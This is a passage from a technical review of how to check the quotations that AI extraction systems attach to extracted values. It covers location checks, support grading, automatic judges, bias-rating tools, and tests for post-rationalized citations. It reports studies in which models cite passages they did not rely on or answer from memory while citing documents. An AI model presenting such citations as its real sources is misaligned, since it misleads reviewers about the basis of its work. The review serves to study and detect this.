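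Scanned documents create a similar difficulty. Software converts each page image to text, and it sometimes misreads a character. Suppose it reads the "118" in the trial report as "1l8", with a letter in the middle. A model that works from the page image will quote the number correctly, but the location check will reject the quotation because the text file is wrong. If the software instead reads "118" as "113", a model that works from the text will copy "113" and pass an exact match. The reviewer would have to look at the scanned page to find the error.

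### What a match proves

A pass proves that the excerpt's words occur in the text the software searched, which may differ from the original document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the figures and tables in their guidelines, so the check compares a quotation from a table with the model's transcription rather than with the table itself. Wang points out that another language model wrote the source descriptions, so an excerpt can match a description exactly even if the description is wrong about the species.

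A match can also be in the wrong place. The excerpt "118" would pass if 118 appeared anywhere in the trial report, even as a page number. Of Mistral Small 4's excerpts in the veterinary test, 41.5% matched exactly on the cited lines and 49.7% matched somewhere in the cited article, so about one in twelve matched text only elsewhere in the article. Designers can reduce chance matches by setting a minimum length. Yeginbergen and colleagues require 20 characters, which "Participants analysed: 118" meets with 26.

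The largest gap is between excerpts that appear in the source and excerpts that support the answer, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed their study to measure it. They had a model write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, so that each question had an answer in the text. One model selected the relevant sections for each question in advance, and all fourteen tested models received the same selection. Each tested model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim.

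Software checked that the quotations appeared in the source, allowing for ellipses and normalised text. Another language model received only the question, the claim and its verified quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 91% and 89% of the time.

| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims with full support |
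|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verified quotation to more than 90% of their claims. For these models, checking that a quotation appears in the source finds few errors and is almost no help in telling which models give adequate evidence. Claude Opus 5 produced 1,065 quotations, nearly all of them genuine, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In two repeat runs, the figure was about 43%.

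The quotations were nearly always relevant, and most of the shortfall came from claims that contained a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quotation included the recommendation and the dose, but not when to start. Longer claims had this problem more often, but length explained only part of the difference between models.

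Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections again for details that Claude Opus 5's excerpts didn't support. It found verbatim text supporting those details for 316 of the 345 affected claims. Adding this text to the excerpts would raise the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support to 85.1%. So Claude Opus 5 had mostly taken these details from the guidelines but quoted too little of them.

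The instructions were partly responsible, because the researchers originally asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the quotations became about 27% longer, and full support among claims with verified quotations rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. This change is easy to make in an extraction prompt, but it raised the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims with full support to only 54.0%.

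Extraction is probably easier than answering clinical questions in this respect, because many fields hold a single fact, such as the value 118, which an excerpt can't support only in part. Wang checked 100 records from the species database and found that the excerpt supported the value in every one, but Wang had built the pipeline and was the only reviewer. Fields that hold a summary or a list of outcomes are much more like the clinical claims, because a short, genuine excerpt can easily support one part of the value and leave out the rest.

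## Judging whether the excerpt supports the value

A search can show that an excerpt is genuine, but an expert or another language model still has to read it to decide whether it supports the value, and both make mistakes.

### Full, partial and no support

In 2024, one of NIST's TREC contests tested systems that answer questions with citations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how assessors graded the cited passages on three levels. A passage gives *full support* (scored 1) if it backs everything in the statement that cites it, *partial support* (0.5) if it backs only some of the statement, and *no support* (0) if it backs none of it.

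The same levels work for extracted values. In this table, each excerpt comes from the invented trial report.

| Field | Value | Excerpt | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number analysed | 118 | "Participants analysed: 118" | Full |
| Number analysed, and when | 118, at 12 months | "Participants analysed: 118" | Partial, because the excerpt gives no time |
| Number analysed | 120 | "We randomised 120 people" | None, because people can leave a trial between randomisation and analysis |
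| Number analysed | 118 | "112 completed follow-up" | None |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. The quotation is real, contains the number, and is about the right people, so it passes a location check and might well get past a hurried reader. Assessors and models in the TREC study judged support by putting "according to the citation" in front of the statement. This helps here because "According to the sentence 'We randomised 120 people', the investigators analysed 120 people" is plainly false. The study's definition of "no support" helps less because it describes the passage as completely irrelevant. Instructions for reviewers should probably say that an excerpt on exactly the right topic can still give no support.

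Whether an excerpt supports a value also depends on the field. For example, "We randomised 120 people" fully supports 120 as the number randomised. Anyone judging support therefore needs the field's definition as well as the value and the excerpt.

Partial support causes the most disagreement. Thakur and colleagues compared grades from NIST's assessors and the model GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of statements and passages. The grades matched for 56% of the pairs. The assessors graded 2,338 pairs as "no support", often where GPT-4o's grade was partial support, while GPT-4o graded 1,211 pairs as "no support".

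The assessors were sometimes wrong. Another person reread a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had marked unsupported statements as supported, perhaps because they knew them to be true. A reference standard based on a single reading by one person will contain errors like these. Designers can avoid some of them by splitting a value with several parts into separate fields.

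### Wrong values and bad excerpts

Two records in the table have excerpts that don't support their values, but they need different corrections. The value 120 is wrong, so the reviewer has to find the right one. The value 118 in the last row is correct and needs only a better excerpt, so it shouldn't be deleted.

When the excerpt doesn't establish a plausible number, a reviewer can't tell from the record alone whether the number is right and has to open the report to find out. Some of these unsupported numbers are correct, so an audit that counts only unsupported values overstates how many are wrong, while counting only wrong values hides how often the excerpts are useless.

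### The TASCopilot audit

An audit at the NIST Center for Neutron Research counted the two faults separately. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for scientists who study materials by scattering neutrons from them. Part of the system extracts facts from published papers, such as the material, instrument and temperature, and stores each fact with a quotation. For the audit, the language model Gemma 4 extracted 492 facts from 33 papers. It received only each paper's title, abstract, figure captions and a 3,000-character passage about the experiment.

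Two of the system's developers reviewed the facts. They chose between five verdicts:

- *correct*, where the value is right and the citation is sound;
- *wrong field*, where the system has stored real information under the wrong heading, as when 120 appears as the number analysed;
- *too vague*, where the value is too imprecise to use;
- *unsupported*, where the quotation does not back the value;
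- *OCR or chunking failure*, where the value is right but the quotation is defective. (OCR is the software that turns page images into text, and chunking is the splitting of a document into pieces.)

The last verdict covered quotations that pointed to the wrong part of the paper or were duplicated, paraphrased, assembled from separate fragments or garbled by text extraction.

The system had already given each fact a status of its own, so Jacobson and colleagues could compare the status with the human verdicts.

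| Status from the system | Correct, with a sound citation | Right value, defective citation | Other faults | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 186 | 27 | 55 | 268 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 14 | 13 | 45 |
| Not found | 18 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 268 facts that the system marked as supported, 69% were correct with a sound citation. Another 10% had the right value but a defective citation, so the value was right for 213 facts, or 79%. The remaining 55 facts were in the wrong field, too vague or unsupported.

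The status the system gave a value was a weak guide to whether the value was right. It had marked 45 facts as ambiguous, mostly because a citation was missing or software couldn't find the quotation, but 32 of those values (71%) were right. For the 18 confirmed "not found" answers, the reviewers confirmed only that the facts were absent from the text the model had received, so the facts could have been elsewhere in the papers.

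These percentages probably make the whole extraction look worse than it was, because the sample wasn't random. The reviewers started with facts that an automatic check had flagged for a citation problem, and they stopped after reviewing 334 of the 492 facts.

The system marked 401 facts as supported. The reviewers found 186 of these correct with sound citations and never reached 133. Even if all 133 were also correct with sound citations, the total would be 186 + 133 = 319 out of 401, so the true rate for the original extraction was at most about 80%, assuming the verdicts were right.

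### What a stricter prompt changed

Jacobson and colleagues used the reviewers' notes to rewrite the extraction prompt. The new prompt required a short, exact quotation for every fact, and any fact without one was labeled "ambiguous". It also required one fact per item, so a paper that mentions three instruments yields three facts. Each fact had to include its subject, such as the material a temperature refers to. The team ran the new prompt with the same model on the same pieces of the same 33 papers.

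The system now produced 868 facts instead of 492. Software could locate 852 of 860 quotations (99%), compared with 503 of 545 (92%) before. One reviewer then checked a random sample of 60 new records, one of which was a duplicate. Of the other 59, 56 (95%) were correct and had a sound citation. One had the right value, but text extraction had turned a decimal point in the quotation into a colon. In the other two, the system had used the wrong field, storing an abbreviation as a chemical composition and a strain applied to a sample as the sample's form.

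The jump from 69% to 95% doesn't measure the effect of the new prompt. The original reviewers looked at suspicious facts first, while the later sample was random and drawn only from records that did not match a fact reviewed earlier. Splitting lists into single items may have added many easy facts. The developers also tested the new prompt on the same papers whose errors they had used to write it, which gave it an advantage.

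The new prompt probably helped. The sample is small, but with 56 successes out of 59, the true rate is likely between about 86% and 98%, and the original rate can't have been much above 80%. Asking for a short, exact quotation takes little effort, so other designers have good reason to try it. They should test it on documents that weren't used to write the prompt.

### A second reading by the same model

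Reviewing 334 facts by hand takes time, and a large extraction may contain millions. An *automatic judge* is a model that decides whether an excerpt supports a value. Jacobson and colleagues tested the cheapest arrangement, in which the model that extracted the facts also judged them in a separate pass.

The human verdicts included 69 wrong values and 224 facts that were correct in every respect. The judge flagged 32 of the wrong values and 30 of the correct facts. Three rates follow from these counts:

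- detection rate = 32 / 69 = 46%
- false-alarm rate = 30 / 224 = 13%
- share of flags that were right = 32 / (32 + 30) = 52%

(These figures leave out the 41 facts with a right value and a defective citation.)

If an expert read only the 62 facts that the judge flagged, out of 293, and corrected every error among them, they would fix 32. The other 231 facts would still contain 37 wrong values, an error rate of 16%, compared with 24% across all 293 facts before correction. The judge is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but an expert can't safely skip the facts it accepts.

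The share of flags that are right also depends on how many values are wrong to begin with. If *e* is the share of wrong values, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *de* / (*de* + *f*(1 − *e*))

With the audit's figures, *e* is 24% and 52% of flags are right. In the random sample from the revised extraction, 2 of 59 values (about 3%) were wrong. If the judge kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one flag in ten would be right. A better extractor therefore makes the same judge more tiresome to use, because the expert spends most of the time on false alarms.

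As in EviSearch, the judge and the extractor were the same model, which probably explains some of the missed errors. Wrong-field errors are also hard for any judge to catch without a definition of the field. A model could reasonably answer yes if asked only whether "We randomised 120 people" supports the value 120.

The system's location check can't replace judging whether the excerpt supports the value, because it flagged at most 11 of the 69 wrong values. It flagged 36 facts in all, and the reviewers had found fault with 30 of them (83%), but 19 of those 30 were correct values with defective citations.

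### Stronger and more independent judges

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested whether a stronger model would fix this, using a harder task. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into single claims, checked each against passages from European guidelines, and flagged 606 as contradicting them. The researchers checked all 606, and a doctor confirmed the errors.

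Of the 606 flags, 284 (47%) were correct, 235 were mistakes by the judge model, and 87 concerned claims that followed a different source or another edition of a guideline. That 47% is close to the 52% in the TASCopilot audit, even though a different model did the judging.

The researchers then gave the 606 flagged claims to GPT-5.4, with the same passages and the same prompt. It upheld 234 of the 284 genuine errors (82%), but also 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. If the system had kept only the flags that both models raised, 61% of them would have been right, and it would have lost 50 genuine errors. That is an improvement, though a modest one for a much more expensive model. (GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it was independent of the first judge but not of the writer.)

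Disagreement between the judges was more useful than either verdict. GPT-5.4 also checked 300 claims that the first judge had accepted, and disputed 11 of them. The doctor, who didn't know either model's verdict, found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims (27%) and in 2 of 89 claims that both models accepted (2%). Eleven claims are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest sending disputed values to a person first.

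Letting a judge change values is riskier. In Masimov and colleagues' system, GPT-5.4 rewrote whatever the first judge had flagged. The judge had flagged 75 distinct claims by mistake, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong. An extraction system that automatically replaces "unsupported" values could likewise replace correct values with wrong ones, and the wrong value might come with a convincing excerpt.

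A more expensive model isn't reliably better at judging whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 pairs of claims and web sources. Many of the claims contained planted errors, such as a wrong date or a reversed cause. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between the models in judging factual support were within the margin of error.

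These judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the plain negations. Their main fault was rejecting citations that did support the claim, which they did 18% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. Gemma 4 had the opposite problem in the TASCopilot audit, where it missed more than half of the wrong values. The tasks differ, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's ordinary mistakes.

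Judges also differ in how much evidence they require. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Judge | Unsupported claims it flagged | Supported claims it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 54% | 10% |
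| The checker from OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing question-answering systems | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a model trained to test whether one text entails another | 97% | 75% |

Different judges run on the same set of AI-written answers counted between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. Most of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. Three of the judges largely agreed about which citations were supported, but 60% to 80% of the citations that one of them flagged were acceptable to another. A developer's report that "3% of values are unsupported" therefore means very little unless it names the judge.

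Some judges score how well an excerpt supports a value, and a developer can send values that score at or below a chosen threshold to a person. Goo and colleagues set that threshold using examples that people have labelled as unsupported. To catch 90% of bad citations with 99 such examples, the developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. A new bad citation will then score at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, provided it resembles the examples.

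That condition is easy to break. The researchers first used unrelated passages from the same paper as their bad examples. The resulting threshold caught 90% of other unrelated passages, but only 37% of bad citations in a harder set, where the passages were on topic but didn't support the claim. The excerpt "We randomised 120 people" is an example of this harder kind. Developers of extraction systems would do better to set the threshold using real errors from an audit, such as the 69 wrong values at NIST.

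The remaining option is to combine different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the same model and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of known errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. The different model was better at reviewing documents but worse at reviewing code. The experiment can't fully separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one.

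Different models still fail on some of the same claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges identical evidence for claims from three datasets. No judge was best on all three, and in one model family, the largest did best on one dataset and worst on another. Every judge declined to decide some claims that had a definite answer in the answer key, and the judges often declined the same ones. The evidence may have been too thin in those cases, or the models may have made the same mistake. Either way, a third or fourth judge would probably add less than the second.

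### Good excerpts beside wrong conclusions

Most of the values discussed so far are facts that a document can state outright. Some fields instead require a conclusion, which can be wrong even when the excerpt is the passage an expert would choose. RobotReviewer, an early system for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, shows how this happens.

Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace (2015) trained *RobotReviewer* on 12,808 trial reports that Cochrane reviewers had already assessed for bias. The reviewers had often quoted the report to justify a rating, so software could find each quoted sentence in the PDF and label it as relevant without anyone annotating the reports again. One part of the system learned from these examples to pick out relevant sentences for each type of bias. Another part learned to rate the trial as either "low" or "high or unclear" risk, using the words of the whole report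 and giving separate weight to words in the relevant sentences.

Twenty experienced reviewers rated sentences without knowing whether RobotReviewer or Cochrane's reviewers had chosen them. RobotReviewer offered three sentences per trial, and the best of the three was rated "highly relevant" for 60.4% of trials. Text quoted by Cochrane's reviewers received that rating for 56.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favoured RobotReviewer, because the human reviewers had quoted only 1.3 sentences on average. When RobotReviewer was limited to one sentence, its figure fell to 45.0%.

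The system's ratings of the trials were worse than the human ones. They matched a published Cochrane rating 71.0% of the time. When two Cochrane reviews had assessed the same trial, their ratings matched 78.3% of the time. Choosing the most common rating for every trial would have matched the published rating 56.4% of the time.

These results are compatible because the experts judged whether a sentence was relevant to a type of bias, not whether it supported the rating. A sentence about how investigators concealed treatment allocation is relevant whether the rating is "low" or "high".

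Even a human rating can go well beyond its excerpt. Marshall and colleagues reproduce a Cochrane entry on allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. The reviewers rated the risk as high and quoted the words "using a table of random numbers". Those words describe how the investigators generated the sequence, but not whether they hid it. The reviewers added "Probably not done", inferring this from what the report leaves out. Someone could check the quotation in seconds without learning whether that inference was fair.

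A trial report may not contain the evidence needed to judge some types of bias. To find out whether investigators left out inconvenient results, for example, a reviewer has to compare the report with the plan they wrote before the trial. RobotReviewer and the human reviewers each found highly relevant text on this point for only 4.6% of trials.

*ROBoto2*, a 2025 successor, uses language models and a newer Cochrane form that breaks the judgement into 22 questions, such as "Was the allocation sequence random?" The software retrieves the three paragraphs most similar to each question. A model then answers the question from those paragraphs and explains its answer. An expert can change the answer, edit the explanation, rate the paragraphs or add others. The software then follows Cochrane's flowcharts to combine the answers into a rating.

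The gap between excerpts and conclusions persisted in *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025). Experts used the system on 276 trials of treatments for children, approving 78.0% of the passages they rated but replacing 42.4% of the model's answers. They rated fewer than a fifth of the passages, and the model was GPT-3.5, which was already old, so neither figure is strong evidence of how a current system would perform.

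A further test shows more directly that finding the right passage isn't enough. When Chintalapati and colleagues gave four models the passages that experts had chosen, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the experts' answers. It scored 0.71 with the full paper, though on a much larger set of questions, since the experts had marked a passage for only about a tenth of them. Newer models would probably do better, but disagreement among the experts limits how well any model can score. Two experts who assessed the same 20 trials scored 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled all their differences after a meeting.

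Some of the form's answers can't have a supporting excerpt. If a report mentions randomisation without describing the method, the guidance allows "probably yes" for a large trial run by an experienced unit, because the journal may have left no room for details. That answer depends on the reviewer's knowledge of the unit and the journal. The models in the study tended to answer "no information" instead, which led to harsher ratings when the flowcharts were applied. Without expert corrections, the system rated 101 of the 276 trials as high risk, while the experts rated 47 as high risk.

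## Whether the excerpt is where the value came from

An excerpt can support a value that the system got from somewhere else. Such an excerpt lacks *faithfulness*, because the system did not rely on it to produce the value.

Support and faithfulness can each occur without the other. If a system reads "112 completed follow-up", interprets it as "analysed" and returns 112, the excerpt is faithful but doesn't support the value. The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose the invented trial is famous and its results appeared many times in the language model's training text. When prompted for the number analysed, the model produces 118 from memory, then finds the row "Participants analysed: 118" and copies it out. The value is right and the excerpt fully supports it, but the model didn't use the excerpt to produce the value. The record is identical to one from a model that took the value from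 the table.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents found by a search.) They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Faithful and post-rationalized citations can look identical, so Wallat and colleagues changed the documents and observed the effect on the citations. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

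1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages, with citations attached to particular statements.
2. The researchers took one cited statement, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

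A stray phrase at the end of a passage gives a reader no information, so a model that cites the passage because of it is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited a passage altered this way 12% of the time when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages apparently cover only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the original statement reappeared.

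The paper's summary reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that this figure comes from a test designed to provoke unfaithful citations, so it does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They ran the same documents without the planted words and calculated

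effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control matters most for passages the model had already cited for another sentence, because it will often cite them again whatever words the researchers plant. When these passages were altered, 79% to 90% received a citation somewhere in the answer, but the control rate was 100%, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. For passages the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate was zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and therefore the original answer.

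In that second group, the model followed the planted words for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but their pooled counts give 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The control subtracts nothing here, so it doesn't explain why the rate is so far below 57%. The two studies used different models and chose the planted words differently, and Khan and Bhuyan scored every answer, including those where the original words did not reappear.

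They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct final answers. None cited significantly more faithfully than the original model on any of the four sets, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The tests would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. The result makes sense because the reward ignores citations. All the models received fixed passages, so the agents might behave differently when they do their own searching. In an extraction system, a model that gets more values right won't necessarily be better at showing where they came from.

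One of the examples shows a weakness in the test. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. But it may have taken the answer from the Ledger passage both times. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that citing the altered passage could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since it did contain those words.

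### Changing the value in the source

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where answers come from. Their software replaced a value, usually a year, with a false one everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. A model that reports the false value must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original must have used something else, presumably its memory. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, but the model still answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages.

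Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers with a clear result came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, though even the largest is small by current standards. Some of these answers from memory are reasonable, because a model should not rely on an absurd date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century.

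When the model answers from memory about one of the altered passages, its answer contradicts the passage it cites, and a careful reader could catch the mismatch. In an ordinary document the answer and the passage agree, so checking whether the passage supports the answer won't reveal that the model answered from memory.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. This suggests that answering and citing can be partly separate processes, at least in a small model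 answering one-fact questions.

### From answering questions to extracting values

These experiments used general-knowledge questions, many of which a model can answer without documents. Extraction systems report what one document states, and few models will have memorised the number of people analysed in an obscure trial. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 13.2% of the time when it could produce the value without the passages, and 2.9% of the time when it couldn't. So post-rationalization from memory is probably rarer in most extraction work than in these experiments.

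Famous papers may be an exception. *PaperAsk* (2025), a test of how well chatbots find and read research papers, found that models kept giving the same wrong answers about well-known papers even when the retrieved text contradicted those answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) acknowledges that some of its 536 papers may have been in its models' training data, which could inflate accuracy on data fields where memory of the paper helps.

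A team can test whether a model could have recalled a value from memory by asking for it without supplying the document. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model only a paper's reference and main claim, and asked for the size of the effect. For the trial report, the prompt would contain the title and the question "How many participants were analysed?" A correct answer shows that the model could have used its memory, but not that it did. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, could produce 220 values unaided, but when given altered passages, it followed the passage for 191 of them.

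In extraction, the value can also come from a part of the document other than the excerpt. A system might read 118 in the abstract but show a table row as the source. Some designs separate the two deliberately. For example, EviSearch displays the quotation its verifier found, which may not be the one its extraction agent used. The verifier's quotation can still be excellent evidence, perhaps better than the agent's.

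### When repeated runs give different excerpts

If a system gives the same value twice with different excerpts, it may have chosen the value before the excerpt. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on this in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, using papers from seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They wrote and refined prompts for ten fields per review, then ran them in Elicit on eight new papers from each review. A colleague repeated every extraction from a different user account with the same files and prompts. Exclusions left 536 pairs of values to compare.

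| Part of the record | Matched across accounts | Matched after Elicit changed its algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 476 (89%) | 412 (77%) |
| Supporting quotes | 200 (37%) | 51 (10%) |
| Stated reasoning | 158 (29%) | 0 |

Lagisz and colleagues report in their abstract that 46% of the supporting quotes matched across accounts, but in their detailed counts, 46% is the share that *differed* (248 of 536). The other 88 pairs had a quote missing from at least one run. The last column compares two versions of the product, so it doesn't measure how much a single version varies.

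Several innocent explanations could account for much of the difference. A paper may name its study species in a dozen places, any of which would be a valid source. Many of the fields were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper had a registered protocol, and no single passage proves that something is absent. The researchers don't explain how much two quotes could differ and still match, so a longer and a shorter version of one sentence may have counted as different. They also didn't have two people choose quotes independently, which would have shown how much people's choices normally vary.

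In a later experiment, reported in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) gave models US regulatory documents for blood glucose meters and asked whether they met particular requirements. Suzuki's company built a system designed to give identical results every time, which the paper presents as the alternative. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to each of 14 commercial services five times in a day. With Claude Opus 5.5, accessed directly from Anthropic, the verdict changed on 11 prompts, the exact quotations on 37, and the location of the quoted passages on 23. So some of the variation was only in wording, but the model also often quoted a different part of the documents.

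Even that doesn't establish unfaithfulness. A model could rely on the abstract in one run and the table in the next, and cite each correctly. Conversely, a model that has memorized 118 and then searches for the number might find the same table row every time, so its excerpts would be repeatable but unfaithful. The Elicit results are therefore only weak evidence of post-rationalization. Checking whether both quotes in each mismatched pair support the value would at least show how often the paper had two suitable passages.

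### Whether an auditor should care

An auditor checking a single value can reasonably ignore how the system produced it. The auditor wants to know whether the report gives 118 as the number analysed. If the table does and nothing else in the report overturns it, the value is right even if the model produced it from its training data. A human reviewer can likewise remember a trial and then look up the page without doing anything wrong.

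How the system got a value matters more when an auditor checks some values to judge others. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate for the collection it came from, however the system produced the values, but that estimate may not hold for different documents. Suppose a system reads the right value from 80% of reports and has also memorized the right value for half of the famous trials. Its accuracy would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% on famous trials, but only 80% on unpublished reports. An audit of the famous trials would miss this difference, even if every correct value had a sound excerpt beside it. The system might also keep returning 118 after the investigators publish a correction.

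Post-rationalization can also make excerpts less useful for catching errors. When a system shows the words it misread, the mistake is often visible, as with "112 completed follow-up". A system that searches for justification will instead show whatever best fits the value it has already chosen. Let *e* again be the share of wrong values, *q* the chance that a wrong value comes with a convincing excerpt, and *p* the same chance for a correct value. Then

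share of convincing records that are wrong = *eq* / (*eq* + *p*(1 − *e*))

If 10% of values are wrong, 95% of correct values have convincing excerpts (*p*), and 20% of wrong values do too (*q*), then about 2% of the records with convincing excerpts are wrong. If the search for justification raises *q* to 80%, nearly 9% of those records are wrong, and reading the excerpts has hardly helped.

How far *q* can rise depends on the field. The report of a study that analysed 118 people is unlikely to contain a sentence that convincingly supports 112. When a field requires a judgement, the document may contain quotable support for either answer. One requirement in Suzuki's study was at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a study that used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it quoted a different study in the same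 document, with only two replicates per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". An expert who saw only one of these records could easily have found its excerpt convincing.

An auditor can't tell from a finished record whether the value came from the excerpt, but can test the system on altered copies of some documents. In a copy of the trial report, the auditor would change 118 to another plausible number, such as 116, and see which value the system returns. The auditor would need to make the change in the abstract, tables and page images as well as the main text. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the titles of their passages, so the models could still read the original value there. Because of that mistake, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory 18.7% of the time instead of 8.2%.

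## What an excerpt leaves out: context, conflicting passages and missed facts

An excerpt shows a reviewer a line or two of a document that may run to dozens of pages. Even if the excerpt is genuine, supports the extracted value and is the text the system relied on, the record can still be wrong or incomplete because of something on another page.

The text around an excerpt, such as a footnote to a table, can change its meaning, and a different passage can contradict it. In the invented trial report, a table gives the number analysed as 118. A reviewer who sees only the excerpt "112 completed follow-up" could reasonably take the number to be 112, since some investigators analyse only the people they follow to the end. The system may also miss a fact altogether, which leaves the reviewer with no excerpt to check.

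### When the surrounding text changes the meaning

In *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023), Butcher, Zilka and colleagues describe ELICIT, a tool they built (unrelated to the commercial product Elicit). It finds short passages in long documents and suggests a value for each field, which a person confirms or rejects. They tested it on UK judges' sentencing remarks in murder cases.

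In one field, the reader had to record whether the murder was premeditated. The tool displayed a passage in which the judge said "I cannot find that there was a lack of premeditation" that would count in the defendant's favour, and the reader recorded "not premeditated". Those words end a longer sentence, in which the judge first declined to find enough planning to count against the defendant. So the judge rejected premeditation as a reason for a harsher sentence and its absence as a reason for a lighter one, which "not premeditated" doesn't convey. The double negative probably also contributed to the mistake.

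The reader wrongly confirmed only 5 of 260 values, and Butcher and colleagues attributed all five to contradictions within the passages the tool had found. For plain facts such as a victim's sex, a short passage is usually enough.

### Real quotations chosen for one side

A system that chooses 112 and then searches for support will quote the sentence about follow-up and leave out the table. Researchers have measured how much such selective quotation can mislead people, mostly to find out whether people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. In these experiments, someone deliberately picks genuine passages that favour a wrong answer.

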